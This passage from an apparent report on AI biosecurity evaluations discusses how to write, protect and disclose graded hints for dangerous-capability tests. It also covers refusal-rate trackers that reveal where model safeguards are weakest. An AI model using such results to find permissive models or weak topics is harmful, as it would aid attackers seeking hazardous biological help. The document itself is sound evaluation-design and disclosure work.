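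However, proxies suit hinted tests better than they suit most other tests. At level 2 the evaluator supplies the facts and tests whether the model can combine them, so the model's prior knowledge matters less. The ability to combine facts probably transfers between subjects better than memory does. An evaluator could run the full series of hint levels on harmless questions and ask the real ones only at level 0, where the prompts reveal least. If models that do well on the harmless questions also do well on the real ones, the proxy is more credible.

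Outsiders can inspect a harmless test in full, but publishing it still risks contamination. Evaluators should also be careful about explaining which dangerous task each proxy represents, because the explanation can be an attention hazard.

*Splitting the hints among staff.* If one person writes the facts and another writes the solution, neither can leak the whole series. But then nobody can check that the facts are complete or that level 2 doesn't do part of the calculation. Automatic checks miss most errors of the second kind, so a series that no one has read in full is likely to contain mistakes. Outside reviewers who saw only fragments would have the same problem.

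It is probably better to split the test by question, so that each small team sees every hint level for ten questions and very few people see all 100. Some teams might write more generous hints than others, which would make the levels less comparable, but the teams could all practise on the same harmless examples first.

OpenAI used a secure environment for its expert exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner quotes the company as saying that the experts worked under strong security controls and shared no details beyond the testing group. OpenAI published only their verdict, because specific findings could do harm by "drawing attention to harmful biological insights". Bostrom describes this risk, which he calls an attention hazard, in almost the same words.

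A model in an isolated environment has no internet access, so it can't do an open-book test with free search, and its score may underestimate what it could do for a real user. Only a few people can take part, and others can't easily repeat the work. Readers of OpenAI's verdict have to trust two experts whose prompts and evidence they can't see. CSIS recommends public funding for controlled biological facilities and for access by independent evaluators, which would help with the last problem.

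*Stopping below a set level.* An evaluator could decide never to write level-3 hints for real questions. But this would lose evidence such as model C's jump at level 3, which was the only sign that the model understood the questions and could answer in the right format. A level-3 test on harmless questions would help check the format, but wouldn't reveal wrong answer keys in the real test. Stopping early also wouldn't remove the hazard from the idea in level 1.

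A milder measure is to give hints only for questions that the model fails. Model A failed 38 of 100 questions, so three levels and five runs would need 570 hinted conversations instead of 1,500. An evaluator who waits for the level-0 results before writing any hints also avoids writing 62 of the hint series. However, the evaluator could not see whether hints turn right answers into wrong ones, as the crystallography passages sometimes did. Some apparent gains would also be due to chance. A model that gets a question right half the time may fail it at level 0 and succeed at level 2 even if the hint did nothing, so "failure" should mean failing most of several runs.

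*Publishing only aggregate curves.* SecureBio's public tracker reports overall refusal rates for named models and shares the prompts only on request. Marshall and colleagues also withhold the name of one topic "for safety", calling it CA-1. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. Naming the topic would show attackers where safeguards are weakest, although they can still learn from the anonymized result that a gap exists.

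Readers also can't compare results question by question when they see only aggregates. Developers can solve this without revealing any questions by publishing how many answers changed from wrong to right with each hint, and how many changed from right to wrong. Readers still couldn't spot a badly written hint, so someone outside the company has to see the questions and hints.

Overall scores can also carry an attention hazard. Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker can look for the most permissive model, and a public ranking makes that easier. They publish their ranking anyway to put pressure on developers. This is probably the right choice, because anyone can find out in minutes which models refuse a question, and developers have more reason to improve if others can see the comparison.

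### Disclosure and secrecy

Secret tests are hard to trust. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need detailed evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. They cite companies that misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which for years obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. Honest mistakes are also likely, because AI developers often prepare their reports under commercial time pressure.

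Secrecy also benefits the people who control it. Bostrom cites an essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argues that access to secrets brings status and power, so insiders have a motive to call information dangerous. A developer could likewise hide a badly designed test by claiming that its hints are too dangerous to show.

The best argument for keeping hints secret is that a developer can release a hint later if it turns out to be harmless, but can't take back a published one that turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders also learn little about a test's quality from any single hint. They can judge the method from its description, the scores and a few harmless examples.

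Hints may still need protection even though permissive models will discuss the same subjects. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive replies to 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts, but Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether those replies were correct, and a novice would have trouble telling. An expert-checked series of hints would remove that uncertainty, so it could be valuable even to someone who already has a permissive model.

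Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An evaluator who blacks out a single hint tells attackers which one to look for. It is safer to announce in advance that all real hints at certain levels will stay private, so that no item stands out.

Most evaluators could accept a compromise between full disclosure and secrecy. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues lets developers withhold sensitive details from the public if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. Developers may also redact most of an example question if readers can still see how complex it is. A sample in the standard removes the technical content but keeps the approximate length of each missing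 passage and the question's difficulty ranking. CSIS also wants developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse.

The compromise depends on the independent body. A statement that it "reviewed the hints" is worth little unless it could read every level, choose which transcripts to inspect and publish its disagreements. Kantrowitz's worry about insiders applies to these reviewers too, because losing their access would harm them. Two reviewing bodies would be better than one, though each is another place from which the hints could leak.

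### When another hint level is worth the risk

A further hint level is worth adding if the decisions it improves are likely to prevent more harm than the hint might cause:

*q* × *B* > *e* × *H*

Here *q* is the chance that the result changes a decision about safeguards, release or further testing, and *B* is the harm that the better decision would prevent. *e* is the chance that the material reaches someone who would misuse it, and *H* is the harm the material would then enable beyond what the lower levels and public sources already make possible.

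Suppose *q* is 5%, *B* is 100 units of harm, *e* is 1% and *H* is 300 units. The expected benefit is 5 units and the expected harm is 3, so the level is worth adding. But if a harmless version of the test would settle most of the same decisions, the real hints might have only a 1% chance of changing any of the remaining decisions. The expected benefit would then be 1 unit, less than the expected harm, and the evaluator should use the harmless version alone.

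Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, and the invented numbers only illustrate the comparison. The rule is most useful when *q* is close to zero. For example, if a developer already treats a model as having reached the known-threat threshold, hints about known threats may not change any safeguard. The person who designed the test is also likely to overestimate its value. Bostrom suggests including outsiders in decisions about risky research because scholars tend to favour their own fields, and decisions about hints should include them for the same reason.

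*q* may be much higher for the novel-threat threshold, because evaluators there need to know whether a model can reason. But the hints would also be far more dangerous, because writing a level-3 hint requires a nearly complete solution, which for a new weapon would mean designing most of it. No plausible benefit from a better hint curve would justify that, so evaluators should test this kind of reasoning only with harmless problems.
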